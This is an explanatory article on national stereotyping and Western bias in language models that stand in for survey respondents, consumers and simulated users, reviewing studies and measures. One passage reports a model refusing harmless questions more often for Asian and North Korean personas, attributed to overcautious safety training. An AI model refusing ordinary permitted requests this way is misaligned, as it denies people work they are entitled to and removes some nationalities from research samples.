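# Cultural stereotyping and bias when language models stand in for people from different countries

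## What it means for a model to stand in for people from a country

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. People wrote most of that text, much of it about themselves and one another, so a model can continue an interview as readily as an essay. Social scientists, market researchers and software developers use this ability by describing a person to the model, often naming the person's country, and treating the output as a guess at what such a person would say or do.

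A persona prompt describes the person a model should stand in for, and the country label is the name of the country in that description. A simulated respondent is a model that answers survey questions as if it were the described person. Researchers often call a set of simulated respondents a silicon sample. A simulated user is a model that plays the human side of a conversation, usually to test another AI system. The output resembles real people more closely for some countries than for others, partly because of national stereotypes.

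### From a persona prompt to a national figure

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much religion matters to adults in Kenya. The researcher writes a persona prompt, "You are a 34-year-old woman from Nairobi", and perhaps adds the woman's schooling, work and marital status. The researcher then adds a question from a real survey, "How important is religion in your life?", with answers from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important"), and tells the model to reply with only the number. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, used this format with a dozen models, including GPT-5.4.

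A model computes a probability for each possible continuation before it produces any text, so the researcher can read off the probabilities of the four numbers. In an invented example, these are 70, 20, 7 and 3 percent for the woman from Nairobi. Her expected answer is the average of the four numbers weighted by their probabilities, or 1.43. A second persona, a 26-year-old man from Kisumu, might get 40, 35, 15 and 10 percent, for an expected answer of 1.95. Averaging the two personas gives 55, 27.5, 11 and 6.5 percent, with a mean of 1.69. Adding a few hundred more personas gives the researcher a simulated national distribution to compare with the real one.

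Some researchers skip the probabilities and record a single numerical answer from each simulated respondent, as an interviewer would. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 simulated Kenyans for each model and prompting method, and compared their answers with those of 1,266 real Kenyans.

The results depend heavily on where the personas come from. The simplest prompt asks for an average person from the country. Chae and colleagues also tried a long template with slots for age, district, income, religion, personality and exercise habits. Abels and colleagues took real respondents from the target country's survey, turned some of their answers into short descriptions, and had the model predict their answers to other questions. This gives a realistic mix of people, but only where a survey already exists. If a researcher invents the mix and includes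 too many graduates from Nairobi, the figure for Kenya will be wrong even if the model is right about every graduate.

### Respondents, consumers and test users

The practice took its name and much of its method from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 thousands of backstories drawn from real participants in large surveys. In one test, the model completed a sentence about how the person had voted, and the researchers measured the probability it gave each candidate's name. In another, they gave it all but one of a person's answers to a 2016 election survey and asked for the missing one. They reported close agreement with the human data, and coined "algorithmic fidelity" for a model's ability to reproduce the answers of many different subgroups when the prompt describes them properly. By 2025 the paper had more than 1,300 citations, according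 to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025).

All of those surveys were American, and matching how Americans vote is weak evidence that a model can stand in for people in Nairobi. Better models have not settled the question. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a less studied national population and found that its silicon samples still "diverge meaningfully" from the human ones.

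Simulated respondents are appealing partly because interviewing real people is expensive. Alexander's project *Tracking the Pulse of the People* (2022) had a grant of 2,882,000 Swedish kronor, and the polling firm Ipsos interviewed 4,000 South Africans face to face for it between October and December 2024. That is about 720 kronor per interview, although the grant also paid for preparing the data and for a launch event. A silicon sample needs no interviewers or months of fieldwork, and Chae and colleagues list low-cost pilot studies and larger samples among its attractions. Some of the saving depends on earlier surveys, though, because Argyle and colleagues' backstories came from people whom survey organisations had already interviewed.

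Companies have a similar reason to use simulated consumers to rate products. Marketing researchers have proposed them mainly for pretests and pilot studies, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). A firm with dozens of toothpaste ideas can discard the weak ones before recruiting and paying a human panel. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) describes how Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs tried this on 57 product surveys.

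Simulated users, by contrast, help a developer evaluate an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with tools such as a shop's order database, by giving it somebody to talk to. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) defines user simulation as building an agent that can produce the actions a given user might take with a given system on a given task. A well-known example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer-service tasks. In one task, the model plays Mei Davis, a customer with a Denver postcode who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Its instructions include the line "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief." After the simulated customer chats with the agent, a script checks whether the database holds the right changes and whether the agent gave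 her the information she needed.

Yao and colleagues ran each of their 115 retail tasks more than 40 times just to find ambiguous instructions, for a total of over 4,600 conversations. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave such tasks to people in four countries and allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, the 4,600 conversations would take human participants about 700 hours. Human testers also have to be paid, and Balog and Zhai point out that they learn from the first attempt and tire, so researchers can't expect the same person to behave the same way when repeating a test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) is otherwise critical of simulated users but describes them as useful for fast, repeatable experiments.

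### The human yardsticks

To judge a silicon sample, researchers need answers from real people in many countries to the same questions. They most often use the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. Its interviewers ask a representative sample in each country a standard set of questions about religion, family, trust, politics, work and other topics. The seventh round ran from 2017 to 2022 and, together with its sister project, the European Values Study, reached more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions. The eighth started in January 2024, and Alexander expects it to last until the end of 2028. Researchers who test a model from 2026 are therefore likely to compare it with answers several years old, and some of the mismatch may come from real change in the population.

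The European Social Survey covers fewer countries but runs more often. Every two years, interviewers visit newly selected people in more than thirty nations (European Social Survey, *About ESS*). Each country surveys at least 1,500 randomly selected people aged 15 or over (FORS, *European Social Survey in a nutshell*).

Many papers on simulation also use a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who condensed answers to the World Values Survey (WVS) into two axes and gave every country a point. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mostly tracks how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values, which the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes as a measure of how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. According to an explanatory page at KTH, a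 Swedish university, the two axes account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on ten indicators, but people within any one country are scattered widely around its point.

The map can show where a model's answers fall when the prompt names no country. Abels and colleagues had Gemma-4-31B answer as a typical human, and its answers fell among those of Catholic Europe. They describe this as a bias toward WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) populations. The term began in psychology as a criticism of experiments whose subjects nearly all came from such societies.

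### Measuring the distance

Studies in this literature repeatedly use three measures, which can give conflicting results. For example, three imaginary countries might have real average answers to the religion question of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, while a simulation gives 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, regardless of direction. Here the misses are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the error is 0.33. Abels and colleagues divide this error by the length of the scale, which is 3 on a question with answers from 1 to 4, and that gives 0.11. Dividing makes errors on four-point and ten-point questions comparable.

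Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether countries that score high in reality also score high in the simulation. In this example it is 1 because the simulated averages increase linearly with the real ones, but the differences between countries are only half as large in the simulation as in reality.

Averages can hide differences between real and simulated answers within a country. Suppose half the real people answer 1 and half answer 4, while half the simulated people answer 2 and half answer 3. Both averages are 2.5, so the error is zero, even though no simulated person gave an answer that any real person gave. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) detects this difference by measuring how far each distribution lies from an equal mixture of the two, then averaging the two distances. Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no answers in common, like these, score 1. However,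 as Chae and colleagues acknowledge, JSD ignores the order of the answers. It treats mistaking "very important" for "rather important" as just as large an error as mistaking it for "not at all important".

### A right average and a wrong person

"The model stereotypes Kenyans" can mean several things, and the remedy depends on which is meant. In a country where 70 percent of adults call religion very important, a simulation gets this national figure right if 70 percent of its simulated respondents say the same. That may be enough for a researcher who needs only this figure. If the simulation yields 30 or 99 percent, it reproduces a false belief about the country, which anyone can show by comparing the result with published survey totals.

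Suppose the model is then given a persona prompt for a 22-year-old from the same country who never attends services and describes himself as an atheist, but it still answers "very important" because the country label outweighs the rest of the description. The model has applied a true generalization about the country to a man it does not fit. National totals may never reveal the mistake, since errors about other people can cancel it out, so detecting it requires the answers of particular individuals. Abels and colleagues say that their method improves predictions for whole populations, but that accurate predictions for individuals do not follow. A national stereotype can therefore be false of the nation, or it can be true on average and do harm when applied to people it does not fit.

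Each simulated respondent can sound plausible even when the sample as a whole lacks variety, for example because it contains too few atheists or none. Abels and colleagues measure variety by dividing the variance of the answers, a standard measure of spread, by the largest variance the scale allows. In the middle country above, the real population scores 1 and the simulated one about 0.11, although their averages are identical. In principle, a sample can also have exactly the right spread but assign the devout answers to the wrong people.

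The fault that matters most depends on how the model is used. An opinion researcher may accept errors about individuals if the totals are accurate. A company with a product for a small minority needs variety in the model's answers. A correct national average is little help when the model simulates a user for an AI agent, because the agent deals with one customer at a time.

### Countries and cultures

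A country label names a state, which rarely contains a single culture. Ipsos needed seven languages for the South African interviews, and Alexander explains that the country's diversity required a sample about three times the usual WVS size. Cultures also cross borders, as Swahili does between Kenya and Tanzania. When answers differ between two national samples, culture may not be the only cause. Chae and colleagues list the survey year, translation, how people use rating scales and sample make-up as other possible causes.

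Surveys are nevertheless organized by country, largely for practical reasons. National bodies pay for them. Members of the European Social Survey (2024), for example, fund their own national teams, which hire agencies or statistical institutes to visit households. Random sampling also requires something to sample from, and Hadfield and Konya (2026) note in *The Global Representativeness Index* that no complete list of the world's inhabitants exists. The United Nations and Pew Research Center population statistics they use to check a sample are also broken down by country.

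Combining good national samples does not produce a good sample of the world's population. In the World Values Survey data that Chae and colleagues used, India contributes 1,692 people and Kenya 1,266, although India has more than twenty times as many inhabitants. If a researcher pools the countries without weighting them by population, Kenyans' answers count for far more than Kenya's share of the world's population.

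## How national stereotypes get into a model and how they are measured

### National character among people

People largely agree about what nations are like, and psychologists have tested whether these beliefs are true. In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people, most of them students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious versus calm. Any two raters agreed only loosely, with a median correlation of 0.17, but averaging about 81 raters per culture produced a stable description. Men and women gave nearly the same one.

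The researchers compared these portraits with the personalities of real individuals, using 11,479 ratings by people who knew them and 25,732 self-descriptions. Across cultures, the median correlation between the believed and the measured level of a trait was 0.04, practically no relationship. The portraits also exaggerated differences between cultures. They put the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points above the typical Indonesian in conscientiousness, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, while the largest gap between any two cultures in the ratings of individuals was 8 points. *Personality traits across countries* (Kajonius and Mac Giolla, 2017) likewise found only small national differences among 130,602 people in 22 countries.

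Some psychologists think that personality tests are the wrong way to check national stereotypes. People may compare themselves with their compatriots when they fill in a test, so an orderly person in an orderly country may report being average. In *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008) found that outward signs of conscientiousness, such as the speed of postal workers and the accuracy of clocks in banks, correlated strongly with perceived national character but not with self-reports. McCrae, Chan and colleagues (2013) replied in *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes* with new descriptions of national character from 26 cultures, which again bore little relation to measured personality. They also cited an experiment in which people from 21 cultures used much the same standards to judge the conscientiousness of the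 same fictional characters. This result weakens the objection but doesn't explain why the outward signs matched perceived national character.

Lee Jussim, one of McCrae's co-authors, defends the accuracy of stereotypes in general. In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, Jussim counts more than 50 studies and reports that nearly all shared stereotypes correlate with reality at above 0.50. Beliefs about how personality differs by age and sex are one example. Jussim accepts that national character stereotypes are often an exception when judged against personality tests, but says they are more accurate by other criteria. Bian and Cimpian object that many stereotypes are generic beliefs, such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which most people accept although few mosquitoes carry it. Jussim answers that they offer no data on how many stereotypes take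 this form.

McCrae and colleagues limit their conclusion to personality. Countries also differ widely in how religious they are, for instance, and popular beliefs about those differences may well be correct. Text written by people therefore contains both true and false generalizations about nations, often worded in the same way.

### From repeated sentences to probabilities

After each prediction, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. Over many examples, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

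Suppose the phrase "Canadians are very" occurs 1,000 times in the training text, followed by "polite" 300 times and by "tall" 5 times. The best possible predictor of the next word gives "polite" a probability of 30 percent and "tall" 0.5 percent, regardless of how many Canadians are polite or tall.

The frequencies in training text depend on what people write down. Terracciano and colleagues list media, hearsay, education, history and jokes as the channels that spread stereotypes, and most of these produce text. A joke on a hundred websites can count a hundred times unless the developer filters out the copies, while nobody records most encounters with people who don't fit the stereotype. Generic sentences such as "Canadians are polite" can also teach a model a strong link between two words without teaching it how many Canadians are polite, because they give no percentage.

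The link also spreads from the original phrase to related words. A model represents words as long lists of numbers, and training tends to give similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. "Canadian" ends up with a list like that of "Toronto", and "polite" with one like that of "courteous". As a result, the model may insert an apology when it writes a complaint from a customer in Toronto, even if its training text contained no such complaint. A country label in a persona prompt can likewise shift the probability of every later word, because it stays in the text the model uses to predict them.

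A model might learn a national stereotype from text that never describes a nation. Snefjella, Schmidtke and Kuperman (2018), in *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, used 40 million tweets to find the words and emojis that most distinguish Canadians from Americans. They showed the 120 most distinctive items from each country to people who did not know the purpose of the study, and asked what sort of person would use them. The answers closely resembled the usual stereotypes of the two nations, although personality data from Terracciano and colleagues show that Canadians and Americans differ by no more than 2 points on any of the five broad traits. The tweets can't show whether the language produced the stereotypes. But a model that imitates how Canadians write may well sound more stereotypically Canadian than Canadians' personalities justify.

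### What training a model to be inoffensive changes

Developers then train the model further to make it a helpful and inoffensive assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. After this training, a model that might have completed "Canadians are" with an insult tends to reply that people vary.

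Training on human ratings changes a model's openly stereotyped statements because raters see them and object. When a model chooses between two equally qualified job applicants, one from Toronto and one from Houston, raters have no reason to object to either choice. A preference for one city becomes visible only over many such choices, so the training can leave it in place.

In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) used a political questionnaire to compare direct and indirect cues in eight models. Scores run from −1 (left or libertarian) to 1 (right or authoritarian). Telling Gemini-2.0-flash in English to answer as a French-speaking person moved its scores by less than 0.03, while asking the questions in French moved them 0.24 to the right on economics and 0.22 toward authoritarian positions. The two Llama models' scores moved little in most tests. Löhr and colleagues call the effect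 of language an implicit stereotype, but it may simply reflect the political content of French text. Deciding between these explanations would require at least answers from real French speakers.

*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude-Sonnet-5. It compared China's 34 provincial-level regions, but the same design would work for countries. Each model rated its "default impression" of each region's residents from 1 to 5 on four warmth traits, such as friendliness, and four competence traits, such as intelligence. Each model also chose between two candidates who differed only in region, in nine tasks about education, work and personal relationships. Every pair appeared in both orders, for a total of 10,098 choices per model.

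Claude-Sonnet-5 distinguished least between regions in its ratings, with an average standard deviation of 0.43, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 distinguished most, with 0.66. In the choices, Claude-Sonnet-5 was one of the two models that distinguished most, averaging 0.28 over the nine tasks, and GLM-5.2 distinguished least, with 0.26. This reversal is weak evidence that polite ratings hide a bias, because the gap in the choices is small and the choice score magnifies small preferences. The score records only which candidate the model picked, so a model that always follows one fixed ranking of the 34 regions gets a standard deviation of about 0.30, however weak the preferences behind the ranking are. Claude-Sonnet-5 reached that ceiling on four of the nine tasks.

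In many cases, the models still chose between otherwise identical people by region alone, applying a generalization to individuals without any evidence that it fitted them. Both studies are consistent with the idea that training removes open statements and leaves less obvious preferences. However, neither team tested a model before and after that training, so the studies can't show that it caused the difference.

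The six models gave regions with larger economies higher competence scores, with an average correlation of 0.81, and somewhat lower warmth scores. They also ranked the regions similarly, with an average correlation of 0.88 for competence, so researchers can't expect averaging several models to cancel out a shared error.

This agreement doesn't make the ratings accurate. Northern and southern Italians both believe that southerners are warmer and northerners more organized, yet their measured personality profiles are indistinguishable, according to *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*. Di and colleagues did not compare the models' impressions with measurements of the residents, so the study can't show which impressions are false.

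### Lists of stereotypes and national personas

An older approach starts from a list of stereotypes that people are known to hold. *SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) used language models to generate possible associations between groups and attributes, and raters from many parts of the world then judged which were stereotypes in their societies. The raters were needed because models also generate associations that only look like stereotypes. The list was in English, and Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues followed it with *SeeGULL Multilingual* in 2024.

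When people confirm that the beliefs in a list of model-generated stereotypes exist, the list comes closer to identifying stereotypes than a comparison of outputs alone. It doesn't show that the beliefs are false, and it leaves out any stereotype the models didn't generate.

Other researchers give the model a nationality and look at what changes. Kamruzzaman and Kim did this to study models' perceptions of countries in *Exploring changes in nation perception with nationality-assigned personas in LLMs* (2024). If a simulated Pole and a simulated Kenyan rate Germany differently, the difference could reflect stereotypes of Poles and Kenyans or a real difference in opinion between the two countries. Polls from both countries could help settle which it is.

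Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, applied the approach to emotions. They took 7,665 short descriptions of real events, such as a fight with one's parents, and prompted four small models to answer what a person from each of 110 countries would feel, while taking on that person's persona. They tested each of the 843,150 combinations with three prompt wordings. Shame appeared more often in the answers for countries in Asia and the Pacific, and fear and joy appeared more often for African ones. Every persona faced the same events, so the country label must have caused these differences.

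The events came from a survey that recorded what respondents in 16 countries had felt, so the models' answers could also be compared with people's. When the models chose from seven emotions, they identified joy correctly in 85 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the country. For shame, the figure ranged from 20 percent for Australia and the United States to 65 percent for Malawi, while random guessing would give 14 percent. But these figures don't show whether the models attribute too much shame to Asians, because a model that answered "shame" to everything would score perfectly on the events that people found shameful.

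When asked about a heated discussion with a spouse over a new house, Llama3.2-3B used culture to explain the feelings of Chinese and Indian personas, but not those of an American one. It chose shame for the Chinese persona and cited Confucian values. For the Indian persona, it chose frustration and described heated discussions as common in India. It described the American persona as anxious about the relationship and did not mention nationality.

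Stereotypes sometimes made the guesses more accurate. When the prompt also gave the person's sex, accuracy on anger rose from 66 to 78 percent for men from Malawi, and accuracy on fear rose from 82 to 87 percent for women from Austria. Kamruzzaman and colleagues note that the gains were concentrated in emotions that stereotypes assign to each sex, while accuracy on joy and guilt mostly fell. As Jussim would expect, a generalization can be useful on average, but it still leads to wrong guesses about men who were frightened and women who were angry.

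Refusals also varied by country. Llama3.2-3B declined to answer in 6.0 percent of cases for Asia and the Pacific, compared with 3.3 to 3.8 percent for other regions. For a North Korean persona, it refused to answer even about "Getting into a crowded bus". Kamruzzaman and colleagues suspect that overcautious safety training causes these refusals. If so, training meant to prevent offence can remove some nationalities from a simulated sample.

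### What a model assumes from a name

A persona prompt can suggest a culture without naming a country. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, collected 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries. They prompted four models with "My name is [name]" and asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. They used another model to classify whether each answer leaned toward a particular culture, and its classifications matched human labels for 95 percent of a sample of responses.

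Models favour some cultures even when the prompt contains no name. In an experiment by Pawar and colleagues, they drew most often on Japan and India, an exception to the Western default (the tendency of models' answers to lie closest to those of Western populations). The researchers therefore subtracted the share of culturally slanted answers without a name from the share with one. For Korean and Russian names, Llama-3.1-8B's suggestions from the matching culture still rose by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little effect or even reduced such suggestions in some models. When several countries shared a name, the answers often leaned mostly toward one of them. About 12 percent of the answers to "James" leaned toward the United States, and fewer than 1 percent toward Canada.

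This method detects a presumption, which may or may not be a harmful stereotype. Korean suggestions may be welcome to a user in Seoul but absurd to someone with a Korean name who grew up in Denver. Test designers can introduce the same ambiguity by accident. Mei Davis, the customer in *τ-bench*, has an East Asian first name and a Denver postcode, and a model simulating her could base her speech on either.

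### Scores that do not rank nations

Readers can easily mistake a bias score for a ranking of countries. For *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) gathered 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German that expressed stereotypes about gender, race or religion. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, repeatedly chose between a stereotypical version of each post and one with the groups swapped. None of these tests concerned nationality itself, but some posts came from country-specific forums.

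If a model picks the stereotypical version *X* times out of ten, its score is 2|*X* − 5|/10. An even split scores 0, and ten choices either for or against the stereotype score 1. The score therefore measures how consistently a model leans one way, but not which way. Choosing at random gives an average score of about 0.25, because ten coin flips rarely split evenly.

The average was 0.28 for posts from Australian forums and 0.22 for posts from Canadian ones, which is slightly below what coin flips would produce. It was 0.33 for Mexico and 0.30 for Spain. These averages don't show that Australians are more prejudiced than Canadians. Sun warns against ranking national populations this way, because the posts also differed in topic and wording, and the scores describe the models' choices rather than the people who wrote the posts.

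### From test scores to simulated people

A low score on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a faithful simulation. Sun cites earlier work which found that tests with fixed options may not predict how a model behaves in longer responses. Di and colleagues had models judge people from a region, whereas a simulated respondent has to answer as a person from that region. The emotion experiment is closer to simulation because the model plays the person, but its answers are mostly single words.

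The work of Di and colleagues suggests that a short test may be better at predicting which groups a model will favour than how strongly it will favour them. The advantage of regions with larger economies in the competence ratings reappeared in decisions about work, with an average correlation of 0.76. However, the ratings did not identify which models would discriminate most in the choices.

Short tests could also overstate the problem. Jussim reports that people rely little on stereotypes when they have clear, relevant information about an individual. The tests above mostly leave out such information, while a detailed persona prompt includes it. Given that information, a model may or may not set the stereotype aside as people often do. To find out, researchers could measure several models' stereotypes of twenty countries and have the same models play people from those countries at length,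 with both sparse and detailed descriptions. They could then check whether the models differ most from real people where their stereotypes are strongest.

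## Why some countries are represented worse than others

### Where answers fall when no country is named

Researchers measure a model's Western default by giving it survey questions without describing a person for it to play. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did this with a model from Anthropic, where they worked. They gathered 2,556 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey had asked in many countries, and compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who had chosen it. Their similarity score was one minus the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the questions. The United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America scored highest.

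The model's answers could be far from those of even the highest-scoring country. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent. In the surveys, 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 107 countries and territories. The final version, published in PNAS Nexus in September 2024, covers five OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The researchers told each model to answer as "an average human being", asked it the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, and placed it on the map with the countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, but 3.95 from Ghana and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned toward self-expression values, such as tolerance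 of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. Their answers varied more on religion and tradition, where GPT-4o was more secular than the average country and GPT-4-turbo more traditional.

The default has outlasted these models. Gemma-4-31B, which Abels and colleagues placed among the countries of Catholic Europe, is a much newer example.

### What naming the country repaired

Durmus and colleagues also asked the model how someone from a named country would respond. Across the six countries they tried, the answers on average moved closest to those of the country in the prompt, but some individual answers were badly wrong. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, with no country named, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent, although about 31 percent of both Americans and Russians chose it. Naming Russia in the prompt replaced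 this answer, which was too liberal for Russia, with a national stereotype. The probability of "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9 percent, and the model cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5 percent, although about 42 percent of Russians had chosen that answer.

Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as a person born and living in each of the 107 places. With this instruction, the average distance from the real countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57 for GPT-4o, but only from 2.39 to 2.11 for GPT-3. A distance of 1.57 is still large, roughly that between GPT-4o's default answers and Uruguay's.

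GPT-4o moved closer to 71 percent of the countries and territories. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model must have had usable information about Jordanian values that did not affect its default. But its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. This is probably because GPT-4o's default resembled Finnish values without being based on any particular knowledge of Finns. A developer therefore can't assume that a model whose default fits a country will play people from that country well.

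Since the map gives each country a single point, it can't show whether GPT-4o's simulated Jordanians vary as much as real ones do.

### Training text, language and raters

The usual explanation for the Western default is that some countries supply more of the training text than others. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is in English. The makers of training datasets are even more concentrated. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the total.

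These figures on where text comes from are only a rough guide to what a model can learn about a country. Newspapers in Nairobi publish in English, for example. *Implicit bias in digital health* provides more direct evidence by comparing models' answers with public attitudes to health. The models were better at representing internet users, people with more education and income, and countries with high internet use. This fits the idea that models learn most about people who write online, although internet users differ from non-users in many other ways.

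Translating the questions into a country's language does not necessarily make a model's answers more representative of that country. Durmus and colleagues tried Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but even in Russian, the model's answers stayed closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared models' political answers in 16 languages and found that they change with the language of the prompt. But languages with similar answers rarely belonged to the same cultural bloc, such as the "civilizations" proposed by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match, the median agreement between the answer groups and the cultural blocs was 0.03 across 330 ways of running the analysis. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) warn in *Multilingual != Multicultural*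 that a model can be good at a language without representing the culture of the people who speak it.

Translating a prompt leaves the training text unchanged, so these results count against a quick remedy more than against English text as a cause.

Later training may also contribute. Durmus and colleagues tested a model whose answers had been rated mostly by North Americans, with a demographic mix close to that of the US census. Yet when the researchers varied the amount of this training, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) reports a different result for nine open models. After training on human preferences, the models' agreement with American opinion rose relative to their agreement with opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but hardly changed relative to Germany, Australia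 or Brazil. Because this result covers nine models rather than one, later training probably does strengthen the lean toward American opinion in many models.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) measured how strongly seven families of models favoured some countries over others, before and after the later stage of training. In Alibaba's Qwen, the spread between countries grew from 3.9 to 30.3 percentage points. Later training shifted the models of all three Western developers against China, and the models of three of the four Chinese developers in its favour. The title attributes the bias to humans, but the comparison can't separate the effect of raters' preferences from that of the example answers and rules that the developer chooses, which are also part of later training.

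### Whether the developer's country matters

If developers shape a model's values in later training, Chinese models might answer like Chinese people, especially since the Chinese government requires them to embody socialist values. Haslett and colleagues tested this with ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The models rated how justifiable 19 actions are, such as divorce and euthanasia, on a WVS scale from 1 to 10, and filled in a 36-item questionnaire about moral values. Each model answered 20 times under every combination of two languages and three personas (Chinese, American or none).

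The researchers compared each model's pattern of high and low ratings with the patterns of thousands of individual Chinese and Americans, scoring similarity from −1 to 1. All 20 models resembled the Americans more. On the WVS questions, the models' similarity to Americans was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference to the gap. Matching the language to the people being compared raised similarity by about 0.04 on the WVS questions, as did matching the persona. On the moral questionnaire, each raised it by less than 0.02.

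The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. No single World Values Survey question accounted for more than about a tenth of the gap. On the moral questionnaire, about a third of the gap came from the items on care for others, which the models and the Americans rated much higher than the Chinese respondents did.

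Both measures have weaknesses. Five models refused to answer some WVS questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, so the main comparison excludes them. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so the questionnaire separates the two nations poorly. Still, all 20 models' answers leaned toward the Americans considerably more than the average Chinese answers did.

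Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the causes because developers keep their training data secret. They suspect English text, training methods designed in the United States, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Later training also usually aims to make models harmless, an aim that overlaps with the care items on which Americans score high.

Some studies do find that models reflect the culture of their developer's country. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared two American models prompted in English with two Chinese models prompted in Chinese. Each pair followed its home country's scores on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which include acceptance of hierarchy. However, the pairs differed in both prompt language and developer, so either could have produced the difference. *AI models as cultural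 beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise found different worldviews in OpenAI's ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot.

These findings are compatible with those of Haslett and colleagues, since two models can differ from each other while both are closer to Americans than to Chinese people. A developer can also make a model's answers more favorable to the Chinese state without making it answer moral questions as most Chinese people would.

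In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested whether three small models, Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, represent people from their home country more accurately than people from elsewhere. The models answered one WVS question, how important God is in a person's life on a scale from 1 to 10, as 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States. The researchers used Slovakia in place of Poland because the latest WVS round doesn't include Poland. They calculated the average number of steps the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the real distribution, then divided it by 9, so that 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible error.

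| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

No model did best on its own country or the stand-in for it, and the Chinese model, Qwen, did worst on China. The Polish model did well on China, with a score of 0.17. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute that score to the distribution of the Chinese answers, 52 percent of which are a 1.

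A model that gives everyone in a country the same answer tends to miss by more when people's real answers are more spread out. If half the population answers 1 and half answers 3, always answering 2 misses by one step on average, for a score of 0.11. If half answer 1 and half answer 10, any constant answer misses by 4.5 steps on average, for a score of 0.5. The average Chinese answer to the question about God is 2.8, so a model that always answered 1 for Chinese personas would miss by about 1.8 steps and score 0.20. Gemma did no better, and Bielik did only slightly better.

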